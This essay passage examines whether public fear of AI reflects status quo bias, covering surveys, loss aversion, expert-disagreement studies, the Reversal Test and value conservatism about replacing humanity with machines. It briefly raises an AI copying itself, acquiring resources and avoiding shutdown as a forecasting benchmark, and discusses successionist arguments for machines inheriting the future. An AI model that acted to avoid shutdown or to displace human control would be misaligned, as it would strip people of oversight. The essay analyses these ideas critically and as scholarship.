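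The effect persists when the stakes are larger. Researchers in California asked electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a much more reliable supply than the other. In that group, 60.2 per cent preferred their current service and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the group with frequent power cuts, 58.3 per cent preferred their current service and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

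Unlike Knetsch, who assigned mugs at random, the researchers could not randomly assign customers to an electricity supply. People who live with power cuts may have bought candles and a camping stove, and people who can't stand them may have moved. This would make it reasonable for some customers to prefer the supply they already had, but I doubt it would explain a gap of more than fifty percentage points in both directions.

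Part of the explanation for such results is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's choices depend heavily on what they count as a loss. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked which of two programmes to adopt. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22 per cent chose it. A project in which 36 research groups repeated classic experiments found the effect again in 2014, and a 2020 study in nineteen countries reproduced most of the original findings on loss aversion and risk.

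Choosing differently between identical programmes is clearly an error, but loss aversion isn't always one. A worker may need her $50,000 salary to pay her mortgage, so losing it would hurt her more than a second job at the same pay would help her. Fear of losing work to AI could be this prudent kind of loss aversion.

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer a harm that comes from doing nothing to a smaller harm that comes from acting. In experiments by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people would not vaccinate a child against a disease that kills ten children in 10,000 if the vaccine itself would kill even five. In their later experiments, people often preferred to let a change happen when stopping it required action. This makes it harder to explain fear of AI by status quo bias. If AI is coming unless governments intervene, omission bias should make people more willing to let it come.

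People also tend to think that something is good because it exists, which Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall call the existence bias. In one of their experiments, with Jennifer Pattershall, people read that acupuncture was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old, and liked it better the older they thought it was. This could be reasonable, since a treatment that has lasted 2,000 years may have passed a test of some kind. In another experiment, people thought a chocolate tasted better when they believed it had been on sale for decades, which is harder to defend. Humanity has existed for about 300,000 years, and some of the confidence that it ought to continue could come from a similar bias.

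None of these researchers studied AI, and status quo bias only partly fits the survey results. Concern has risen fastest among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, whereas objections based mainly on AI's novelty should fade as it becomes part of normal life. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down development of powerful systems, and only 30 per cent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. People who wanted the present to continue would presumably want AI to stop. Status quo bias does fit some workers who have avoided AI. Sanders (2026) reports for the Associated Press that many of these workers in Gallup's February survey preferred to work without it, while others had ethical objections or worried about privacy.

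### Dread, pride and being replaced

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who began studying the perception of risk in the 1970s, found that people judge a technology by more than how many people it kills. In one study, he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, whereas experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths quite closely. Other people's rankings also depended on what Slovic called dread and the unknown. People dread hazards that could kill many at once and that they neither chose nor can control. A hazard counts as unknown if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Christine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated an early version of this research in 2016 and found much the same two factors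 still mattered.

AI scores high on both. It is new, hardly anyone understands how it works, and few people feel they chose it. We would therefore expect strong concern whether or not AI is dangerous, which is the premise of a debunking argument. But Slovic thought it reasonable to care about whether people consent to a risk and who profits from it, and he thought experts who count only deaths leave these things out. AI also has no long record of annual deaths against which to check the public's fears. And three-quarters of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so part of their dread may be a judgment about those leaders rather than the technology.

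Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain why some frequent users fear losing their jobs to it. Frequent users are more optimistic than others about AI's effect on society. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51 per cent of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, compared with 26 per cent of everyone. But they are more worried about their own jobs. Gallup (2026) found that, in most surveys since 2023, workers who use AI at least several times a week have been more than twice as likely as others to think their job will very likely disappear within five years, though only 3 or 4 per cent of all workers think this. Using AI may not be what frightens them, since programmers and copywriters, for example, use it a lot and also have jobs that AI might do.

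Machines might also threaten people's sense that human beings are special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this in *The AI Effect* (2023). Some participants read an article about advances in AI, and others read about something else, such as the remarkable abilities of trees. All then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Compared with the others, those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes they thought machines lacked, such as having a personality or being moral. Their ratings of abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic, did not rise in the same way.

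There is no correct answer to how essential morality is to being human, so the participants made no factual mistake. But the result suggests that people adjust their idea of humanity to keep humans distinct from machines. Someone who said in 1990 that chess was the height of human thought, and now says it never really was, might be doing this, or might have changed their mind because they learned more about chess.

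In an earlier experiment, Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed people pictures of robots that looked more or less human. The most lifelike ones seemed the greatest threat, partly because they blurred the line between people and machines. Many Americans have a similar worry about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it "too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and nearly 60 per cent agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But almost 66 per cent thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, so many people must have felt both hope and worry.

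YouGov also asked whether AI systems should have any legal rights or protections if they became conscious. Fifty-five per cent said no and 14 per cent said yes. This partly supports Robin Hanson's charge that people are partial to their own kind, since a conscious machine could need protection without being dangerous. But the question did not specify which rights, and a person might accept a rule against torturing machines while opposing their right to vote.

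Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni studied how people feel about losing a job to a robot rather than to another person (*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, 2019). Most participants preferred that a person replace other workers who lost their jobs, but most preferred a robot when they thought about losing their own. They compared themselves with a human successor, which hurt their self-esteem, but did not see a robot as a rival in the same way. However, they thought robots were the greater threat to their economic future.

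This result counts against Günther Anders's view that people feel ashamed beside machines, since people in this experiment felt more ashamed beside other people. It also separates pride from fear for one's livelihood. Being replaced by a robot hurt people's pride less than being replaced by a person, but they thought it was worse for their prospects. That prediction may be right. A typist who loses her job to a better typist can apply to another office, but a typist who loses it to a word processor may find that every other office has bought one too.

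Mengchen Dong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,000 people in twenty countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People feared AI judges most and AI journalists least. They were more afraid of AI in roles that they thought needed qualities it lacked, such as fairness or sincerity. Fear was high in the United States, India and Saudi Arabia and low in China, Japan and Turkey. This much variation by country and job would be surprising if fear of AI came mainly from something common to all human minds.

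### How bad extinction seems

Concern about extinction depends on how likely people think it is and how bad they think it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how bad people think extinction would be, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare a future with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. They then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

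Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because extinction would also prevent all the generations who might have lived. Most participants thought extinction was bad and worth preventing, but fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit. Almost half agreed when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, so people imagining extinction seem to think first of the deaths. About three-quarters agreed when they read that survivors would go on to build an extremely good and long-lasting civilisation.

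Philosophers disagree about how much future generations matter, so the participants were not clearly making an error. But their answers changed when the researchers pointed out something that was already true, which suggests that many had not thought about the long-term future until someone mentioned it. If people mostly object to the killing, they might object much less to machines inheriting the world after the last humans had died of old age, though Schubert and his colleagues did not ask about that.

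Caviola, Matthew Coleman, Joshua Lewis and Geoffrey Goodwin later studied how much priority people would give to preventing extinction (*How important is the end of humanity?*, 2023). The median American in their studies put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. This helps explain why people can tell pollsters they fear extinction but vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. It does not explain why voters who think extinction is likely would do the same, since "likely" should mean a chance of more than 30 per cent.

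### What divides people who follow the subject

Most people who answer surveys have given AI little thought. If biases explained the concern, we might expect experts to have abandoned it, but they disagree as much as anyone. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where the experts' arguments diverge. They used transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast episodes from 2018 to March 2026, in which scientists, executives and writers talk for hours.

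They had language models extract what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and divide it into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed to make sense. They then labelled every premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about what causes what, a definition or a value judgment. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers.

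Of the 209 conclusions, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and her colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They then had the models look for claims within each pair that could not both be true. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The researchers were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

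| Kind of claim | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk, and more than four-fifths of those on jobs, are about causes and forecasts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both think human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep modifying itself, and thinks nobody could guarantee its safety forever and one failure might be final. On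 jobs, the main question was whether new work would again replace the work machines take over.

Values matter more in some disagreements than in others. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ on whether the gains will spread and on what a society owes to people who lose out from a change that benefits most. In arguments about AI companions, guests disagreed about values and definitions more often than about forecasts, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

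When Koçak and colleagues compared arguments on the same topic, they found no difference in how much pessimists and optimists relied on values or predictions. If fear of AI were mainly attachment to the familiar, we might expect pessimists to rely more on values and optimists more on predictions. Pessimists gave slightly more premises for each conclusion, 5.85 on average against 5.47 for optimists, though a longer argument isn't necessarily a better one.

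The result on existential risk mostly concerns people who agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether it will happen. Successionists such as Dan Faggella would be glad to see a sufficiently wise AI decide the future. The dispute with them is almost by definition about values, so the result has little bearing on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already reached a similar conclusion in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar collapse by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the worried group and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart, although each group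 could explain what the other thought.

The institute also asked participants what would change their minds. The best single question it found was whether, by 2030, independent testers would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them. This is a reason to doubt Koçak and colleagues' hope that people who disagree about forecasts will come to agree as evidence accumulates. They might, but on this estimate much of the evidence would arrive too late to be useful.

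The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a severe fall in human well-being, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. So the sceptics did not think people would keep their place for ever, but they mostly expected slower change and thought that an extraordinary forecast needs stronger evidence than arguments alone can give. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which is some evidence against the sceptics' expectation of slower change, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

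Unlike a study of transcripts, this kind of study lets participants question one another and bring out values that nobody had mentioned. But it has only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. The podcast study covers far more speakers, but only people one interviewer wanted to talk to. It is somewhat reassuring that studies using such different methods both found that the experts' dispute is mainly about what will happen.

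### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People are often wrong about why they think what they think. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table. Forty per cent chose the pair furthest to the right, and only 12 per cent chose the pair furthest to the left. When the experimenters asked why, shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

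Podcast guests could argue fluently about self-modifying software whether they have disliked the idea of thinking machines since childhood, find it thrilling, or own shares in an AI company. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the reasons people express, which may differ from the reasons that convinced those people. Their method assumes that each speaker means to be coherent, and it supplies any premises the argument lacks. This makes the difference harder to notice, because a gut feeling with a few facts attached would look like reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute has a related problem with the 22 people who argued for weeks and barely changed their views. They may have had deep theoretical differences, as they said, or they may have been defending opinions that had never depended on the arguments.

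One way to test whether a stated reason is real is to remove it and see whether the opinion changes. Simon Friis and James Riley did something like this in *Performance or Principle* (2025), which asked 2,357 Americans about AI taking over occupations from a list of 940. Given what AI could do at the time, people supported automating about 30 per cent of the occupations. When the researchers described an AI that did the work better than people and at lower cost, support rose to 58 per cent. For many occupations, then, people who said they doubted AI's competence seem to have meant it.

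For about 12 per cent of the occupations, including clergy, therapists and people who care for children, most participants thought it would be morally wrong to use AI however well it performed. They were asked to assume that the machine was better, so their objection doesn't come from being misinformed about its abilities, and better machines would not change their minds.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked a similar question about medical scans. Even if AI were proven to read scans more accurately than people, 81 per cent would want both an AI and a human to read theirs, 14 per cent would rely on the human alone, and 3 per cent on the AI alone. The 14 per cent may value a human doctor enough to accept a less accurate reading, or they may not have believed the proof. Wanting both is easier to defend because two readers can catch different mistakes, though a doctor who overrules a more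 accurate machine may also introduce some.

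## Whether preferring things as they are is an error

A patient who wants a human doctor to read her scan, even though a machine would read it better, may have a good reason or may just prefer what she knows. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord designed the Reversal Test to help tell these apart in debates about making people more intelligent. The test works less well for some questions about AI than for others.

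### Why not less?

Bostrom and Ord imagine that scientists have found a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering. They ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance, and leave open whether enhancement might be wrong for some other reason. Nobody can calculate the answer, because we can't predict what a more intelligent society would do, and even if we could, we might disagree about how good it would be. We therefore have to rely partly on intuition, and a biased intuition can mislead us however many facts we collect.

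Opponents of enhancement worried that more intelligent people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons. One opponent doubted there was much to gain, asking what a place at Oxford would be worth if everyone could have one. Enthusiasts could say that the opponents simply disliked novelty, but were themselves open to the charge of simply liking it.

Bostrom and Ord suggest asking people who oppose raising human intelligence whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone says yes. But someone who believes either change would make things worse is claiming that people already happen to have the right amount of intelligence, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

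The reasoning depends on the idea of a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. If a dial has 100 settings, three of which are better than the settings on either side of them, and nobody has tuned it, it has a 3 per cent chance of pointing to one of those three. From almost any other setting, one step in the right direction would improve things. So anyone who says the dial is already in the right place needs to give a reason, such as that somebody tuned it.

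People can also pass the test by saying less would be better. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now, so Bostrom and Ord think he may pass. The US President's Council on Bioethics did worse because it worried that much longer lives might be worth less, said it would not want shorter ones either, and then dropped the subject.

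Passing the test shows only that Sandel isn't favouring the present level of parental influence, not that he is right. Someone who welcomes every possible increase in intelligence also passes, so the test can't detect a bias towards novelty.

### Four reasons to leave the dial alone

Natural selection may already have set some human traits near their best level. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because animals with badly sized hearts tended to die young. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but not for intelligence. Our ancestors did not need to read or do arithmetic. Larger brains used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some improvements may have needed several mutations that never occurred together. Natural selection can also favour traits that don't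 make anyone's life better.

Changing the setting may also cause more trouble and expense than the improvement justifies. The United States might be right to keep miles and pounds, even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. More intelligent children would need new school curricula and harder games, and might not get on with their less intelligent parents. Bostrom and Ord reply that a society would go through the transition once and enjoy the benefits permanently. They admit that weighing the benefits against the difficulties of the transition involves guesswork, which status quo bias could influence.

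A third reason is risk, since it may be wise to leave things alone when a change would probably bring a small gain but might bring a disaster. Bostrom and Ord answer that surprises can also be pleasant, so uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could hardly have foreseen that this would bring poetry and humour. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, accepts that the tribe would have lived longer but sees no good reason to think it would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. A better argument for enhancement is that more intelligent people might be better at preventing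 other disasters, such as pandemics.

People can be cautious about risk without being biased. In *Die Befangenheit zugunsten des Status quo in der Bioethik*, an essay on German opposition to genetically modified crops, Beckstein (2014) points out that a loss usually matters more than a gain of the same size. Suppose a person's well-being is the square root of her income. If she earns 100, her well-being is 10. A gain of 44 would raise it to 12, but a loss of 44 would lower it to about 7.5. She should refuse a bet that makes the two equally likely, but she should accept one with a large enough prize.

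Finally, some people think morality concerns only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, we have no general reason to create more intelligent people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would benefit from a more intelligent younger generation, which might cure more diseases and support them better in old age. Existing adults could also enhance themselves. Almost everyone agrees that eating lead paint and becoming less intelligent would be foolish, so anyone who sees no benefit in becoming a little more intelligent has to explain the difference. A very large enhancement is harder to defend, because it might turn someone into a different person. But children also change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think that is bad for them.

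Bostrom and Ord find none of these reasons persuasive in the case of intelligence, but they don't think change is always better. If a treatment would make everyone four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. They could reasonably decide to stay as they are.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord add a Double Reversal Test for people who think they have met the first challenge. In the test's scenario, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply. It causes mild brain damage, which would lower the average intelligence score from, say, 100 to 95. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently adds five points, so people take it and the average stays at 100.

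Many years later the poison starts to disappear. As the brain damage heals, the average will rise to 105. Almost everyone would find it absurd to pour more poison into the water to keep the average at 100. But if it is better to let the average rise, it seems that people who had never been poisoned should also have taken the therapy, since their average would also have risen to 105.

This story separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever will happen if nobody acts. In the original debate the two are the same, because people who do nothing keep the intelligence they have. Once the poison starts to disappear, people can keep the present level only by adding more. Those who would let the average rise are therefore not attached to the level itself. Bostrom and Ord also think the decision not to add poison already takes the four reasons into account.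 Schools, for example, would need new curricula whichever way the children became more intelligent.

The test can support keeping human height as it is. People might take growth hormone if something threatened to make everyone shorter, then stop taking it when the threat disappeared.

The philosopher Christian Weidemann objected in 2009 that the story can confuse matters, because in many real cases the question is whether the benefits justify the transition costs. Bostrom and Ord can reply that the story includes most of those costs too, when the average rises. But people in the story have already paid for the therapy and grown used to it, and they can undo its effect only by damaging their own brains. Someone who thought 105 slightly worse than 100 might still refuse to poison the water for such a small improvement. The story would be more convincing if lowering the average again were as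 easy and harmless as raising it.

Clarke wrote that no philosopher seemed to have applied the double test in print, but Beckstein had done so two years earlier. In his version, scientists foresee seven years of drought, and farmers replace ordinary maize with a genetically modified kind that can survive it. If the farmers would see no reason to go back to the old maize once the drought ended, they seem to have a reason to plant the new one now. Beckstein still thinks the public's caution is defensible, partly because in real life people often can't go back.

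### Who has to prove what

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to describe their test differently and be clearer about the burden of proof. He also thinks opponents of enhancement can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

The burden of proof matters because people can fail to explain a preference without being wrong. A cook may know that a sauce has enough salt without being able to say why. *Burden of proof in bioethics* criticises writers who make an initial case for a policy and then claim victory if their opponents can't prove it wrong. As worded, the Reversal Test is more modest, since failing it is only a reason to suspect bias. But Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for enhancing intelligence is much stronger than most people realise, and that conclusion depends on their answers to the four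 reasons as well as on the test.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to making people who decline to plan for a hypothetical technology prove that they aren't biased. He thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong people, since those who warn about global warming have to provide evidence for it. He compares the demand to creationists demanding absolute proof from biologists. Clarke rejects the comparison because creationists are trying to avoid overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no similar body of evidence against enhancement.

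Nordmann also accuses philosophers of treating remote possibilities as if they were about to happen. One of his examples is Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. That possibility no longer looks remote, though his general warning may still apply to other technologies.

His better objection is that human traits are connected, so engineers can't improve them one at a time. Making people more intelligent might also make them less patient or more ambitious. Bostrom and Ord can account for such side effects because they ask about the overall consequences of a change. The objection also suggests a fifth reason for leaving the dial alone. Even if nobody tuned the dial, people may have arranged everything else around its present setting, as builders make doors to suit people of today's height. Bostrom and Ord would call the expense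 of rebuilding the doors a transition cost, which is reasonable, but the disruption from changing customs and institutions that nobody fully understands is harder to estimate.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) goes further by defending the bias itself. It argues that humans evolved to be wary of change and that this wariness may contain practical wisdom even when nobody can put it into words. That may be true of old customs, which have had time to fail. But people also felt sure about many customs that turned out to be cruel, so feeling that something should stay as it is isn't enough reason to keep it.

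### Slightly better machines

Bostrom and Ord did not apply their test to AI, but it can be applied there. Suppose someone thinks that AI slightly more capable than today's would be bad for people on balance. She passes the test if she also thinks slightly less capable AI would be better. The many Americans who want AI companies to slow down seem to hold a similar view about the speed of development, since they think the present pace is too fast rather than ideal.

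If she says no, she is claiming that AI in December 2026 is about as capable as it should ever be, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Natural selection did not adapt AI to human needs, and companies release better models every few months because customers want them, not to find the level that suits humanity best. If she also thought AI was at the right level two years ago, when it was much weaker, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

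The double test also applies here. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 90 scans in 100 correctly. An ageing scanner starts to blur the pictures, which would lower the figure to 88, so the hospital installs an update that keeps it at 90. A new scanner then raises the figure to 92. Nobody would want a technician to blur the pictures on purpose to return the figure to 90. So 92 is better than 90, and the hospital would have had a reason to install the update even if the old scanner had been working perfectly.

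This example is about one task, and someone may accept it but still have good reasons to oppose AI that is slightly better at everything. Bostrom and Ord assume that transition costs arise only once, but a worker who has to retrain after every new model faces them repeatedly. An opponent could also say that the next model might be the first that can copy itself and avoid being shut down, so a small increase in ability would bring a large increase in danger. That is a version of the argument from risk, and it needs evidence that such a threshold is close.

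Or she could object that the benefits would go to the wrong people. Monro (2021), in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, accepts that enhancement could help those who receive it, but opposes it because unequal access would probably lead to serious injustice for those who couldn't afford it. Bostrom and Ord ask people with this worry whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. They also point out that once only elites could learn to read, and few people think it would have been better if nobody had. Both replies are less effective when the worry is about AI that takes over people's work, because a neighbour's owning a machine that does my job might make me unemployed, which a neighbour's learning to read usually does not.

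All these answers are claims about wages, dangers or ownership that other people can check. The test is useful here because a worried person has to say which of these she means, if any.

### Replacing humanity

The same test has little force against people who don't want machines to replace humanity. A successionist might argue that, since these people oppose the change, they should explain why the present arrangement is the best one.

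Bostrom and Ord's argument is about small changes. If a soup needs a little more salt, it doesn't follow that the cook should add the whole packet. They accept in a footnote that the argument tends to be less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. On the dial with 100 settings, any particular setting has a 3 per cent chance of being one of the three good ones. If those three are scattered at random, a stretch of 40 settings has about a 79 per cent chance of containing at least one. Someone who opposes a jump of 40 settings therefore needs to believe only that the best place to stop may be somewhere along the way, which is not a strange coincidence.

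The opposite of replacement is also unclear. Machines have so far replaced none of humanity in this sense, so we can't ask whether less replacement would be better. A successionist could choose a different quantity, such as the share of important decisions that machines make. But then an opponent could say that the share should be a little higher or lower without agreeing that it should be 100 per cent.

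The argument from risk is much stronger when nobody can undo the change. Suppose that handing the future to machines has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 60 − 40, or 20, so on Bostrom and Ord's reasoning the uncertainty is no reason to refuse. But if people could first find out which outcome to expect, they would hand over the future only if it was the good one. Waiting would then be worth 60, minus any value lost through the delay, so they should wait unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 40.

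The argument about particular people is stronger too. Bostrom and Ord compare a large enhancement with growing up, but a child who grows up is still there to enjoy being an adult, while a person whom a machine replaces is not. Their *Australopithecus* tribe also enhances itself. If a cleverer species had killed the tribe and taken its valley, the tribe would not have benefited from the poetry that followed. People who upload their minds might be an exception, if the uploads were really the same people.

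A successionist could try to reach replacement through many small steps. Bostrom and Ord describe a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent than today. They ask at which step anyone should have stopped. Society might similarly let machines take over one decision at a time, and find each step an improvement.

But even if every step so far has been good, the next one may not be. A cook who adds salt a pinch at a time should stop when the soup tastes right, and people would likewise have to ask after each step whether more or less change would be better. The danger is that they won't stop in time. Beckstein points out that whoever makes the next decision will start from the new situation and may agree to go a little further, so the result can be far riskier than anything the people who took the first step would have accepted. He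 concludes that it can be rational to allow less change now than you would be happy with. That conclusion is uncomfortable because it could also justify opposing almost anything. It is most plausible where going back would be hard, as Jan Kulveit and his co-authors expect it to be once governments and firms no longer need people.

A different check suits replacement better because it doesn't need a quantity that can be raised or lowered. You imagine that the change has already happened and ask whether you would change back. An article on the Reversal Test describes this check on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively. Its best-known use concerns the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they want. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested asking whether people who were already plugged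 in would unplug, and guessed that many would refuse that too. Later experiments largely supported their guess.

For succession, we can imagine a world where conscious machines have lived well for thousands of years, and somebody proposes replacing them with humans who would live slightly better. Someone who would oppose both this and the replacement of humanity can't be relying only on a preference for humans. She prefers whoever is already there. That could be status quo bias, but in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that favouring valuable things that already exist can be fully rational.

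## Whether humanity should be kept if something better could replace it

Nebel takes this idea from G. A. Cohen (2011), who in *Rescuing conservatism* defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. If this view, called value conservatism, is right, people could accept that machines would be better than humanity and still have a reason to refuse to be replaced. How strong that reason is depends on why existing things deserve this bias and whether a whole species can deserve it.

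### Cohen's argument

Cohen was a socialist who taught at Oxford and strongly opposed the Conservative Party. Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's papers after his death in 2009, explains in the *Editor's Preface* to one volume that Cohen wrote the essay after someone proposed that his college, All Souls, accept outside money. Cohen thought the college should keep its character even if changing it would produce better research.

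Cohen thought people could value a statue as the particular thing it is, and not just for how much beauty it has. They can also value something because of its relation to them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), by Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, gives the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress although she could have a finer one. Cohen also thought people should accept some things as given, without always trying to improve them. He imagined a man, already largely artificial, who is replacing his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this "ghastly", though each new part works better than the old one.

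His main argument is about particular things. Suppose a museum lets an artist scrape a painting off its canvas and paint a slightly more beautiful one there. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world has nothing to regret, because the amount has gone up. She would regret the painting's destruction if nothing replaced it, but an equally beautiful new painting would remove that regret completely. So she can never regret the loss of that particular painting as such.

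Cohen concludes that someone who would give up a thing for a better one never cherished it. You can value a car until a better one comes along, but you can't cherish a friend that way. He also thinks that valuable things are worth cherishing, so he infers that people are right to favour the ones that already exist.

The argument assumes that everything valuable is worth cherishing in this way, which is doubtful. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that nobody minds when one pleasant sensation gives way to a better one, although pleasure is good in itself. Cherishing particular things also does not always mean favouring old ones. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, repeats Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter, Jill, who cares about making each new picture but not much about preserving art. She might even destroy one of her paintings to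 make another that she knows will be worse.

History may explain some of the loyalty that Cohen noticed. Pugh and his colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could have broken up his *David* to make a more beautiful *Eve* from the same rare material. Most of us would want to keep *David*. The objection would be much weaker if he had finished *Eve* yesterday and wanted to break it up for something better still, because *Eve* would have no shared history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who simply adds up value can explain many of Cohen's cases by including historical significance in the total.

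In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien accepts that Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over more standard views, but offers a case that does. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and then perishes. In another, it begins to exist at that same moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for an endless time in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to mind destruction itself. Quigley is probably right to doubt that such an abstract preference explains why people are loyal to their homes and colleges.

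Humanity has far more history than any statue, so both explanations favour keeping it. But a successionist could reply that machines would continue that history, as children do, and neither explanation quite rules that out.

### How strong the reason is

Nebel accepts that nothing deserves to continue merely because it is the status quo. If a genie offered to make Britain drive on the right, at no cost and with no extra accidents, and to give every driver new memories to match, Parliament would have no good reason to insist on the left. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job does have reason to wish he had kept the first ones, however good the new ones are, because his children, unlike the side of the road, mattered for their own sake.

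On this view, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can answer the Reversal Test, because either change might destroy something valuable that already exists, such as a culture's way of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss. In this article he defends what follows from Cohen's principle, but not the principle itself.

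Humanity is more like Job's children than like a traffic rule, so the principle gives people some reason to keep it. Cohen declined to say how strong such reasons are, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen warned readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others. He did say that justice always comes first. Quigley suggests, as an illustration, that a conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, and thinks that tripling its value would be indefensible. If humanity were worth 100, someone who multiplied its value by 1.2 would refuse successors worth 115 but accept ones worth 130. Dan Faggella expects his worthy successor to be worth vastly more than that, so value conservatism alone can't defeat his argument.

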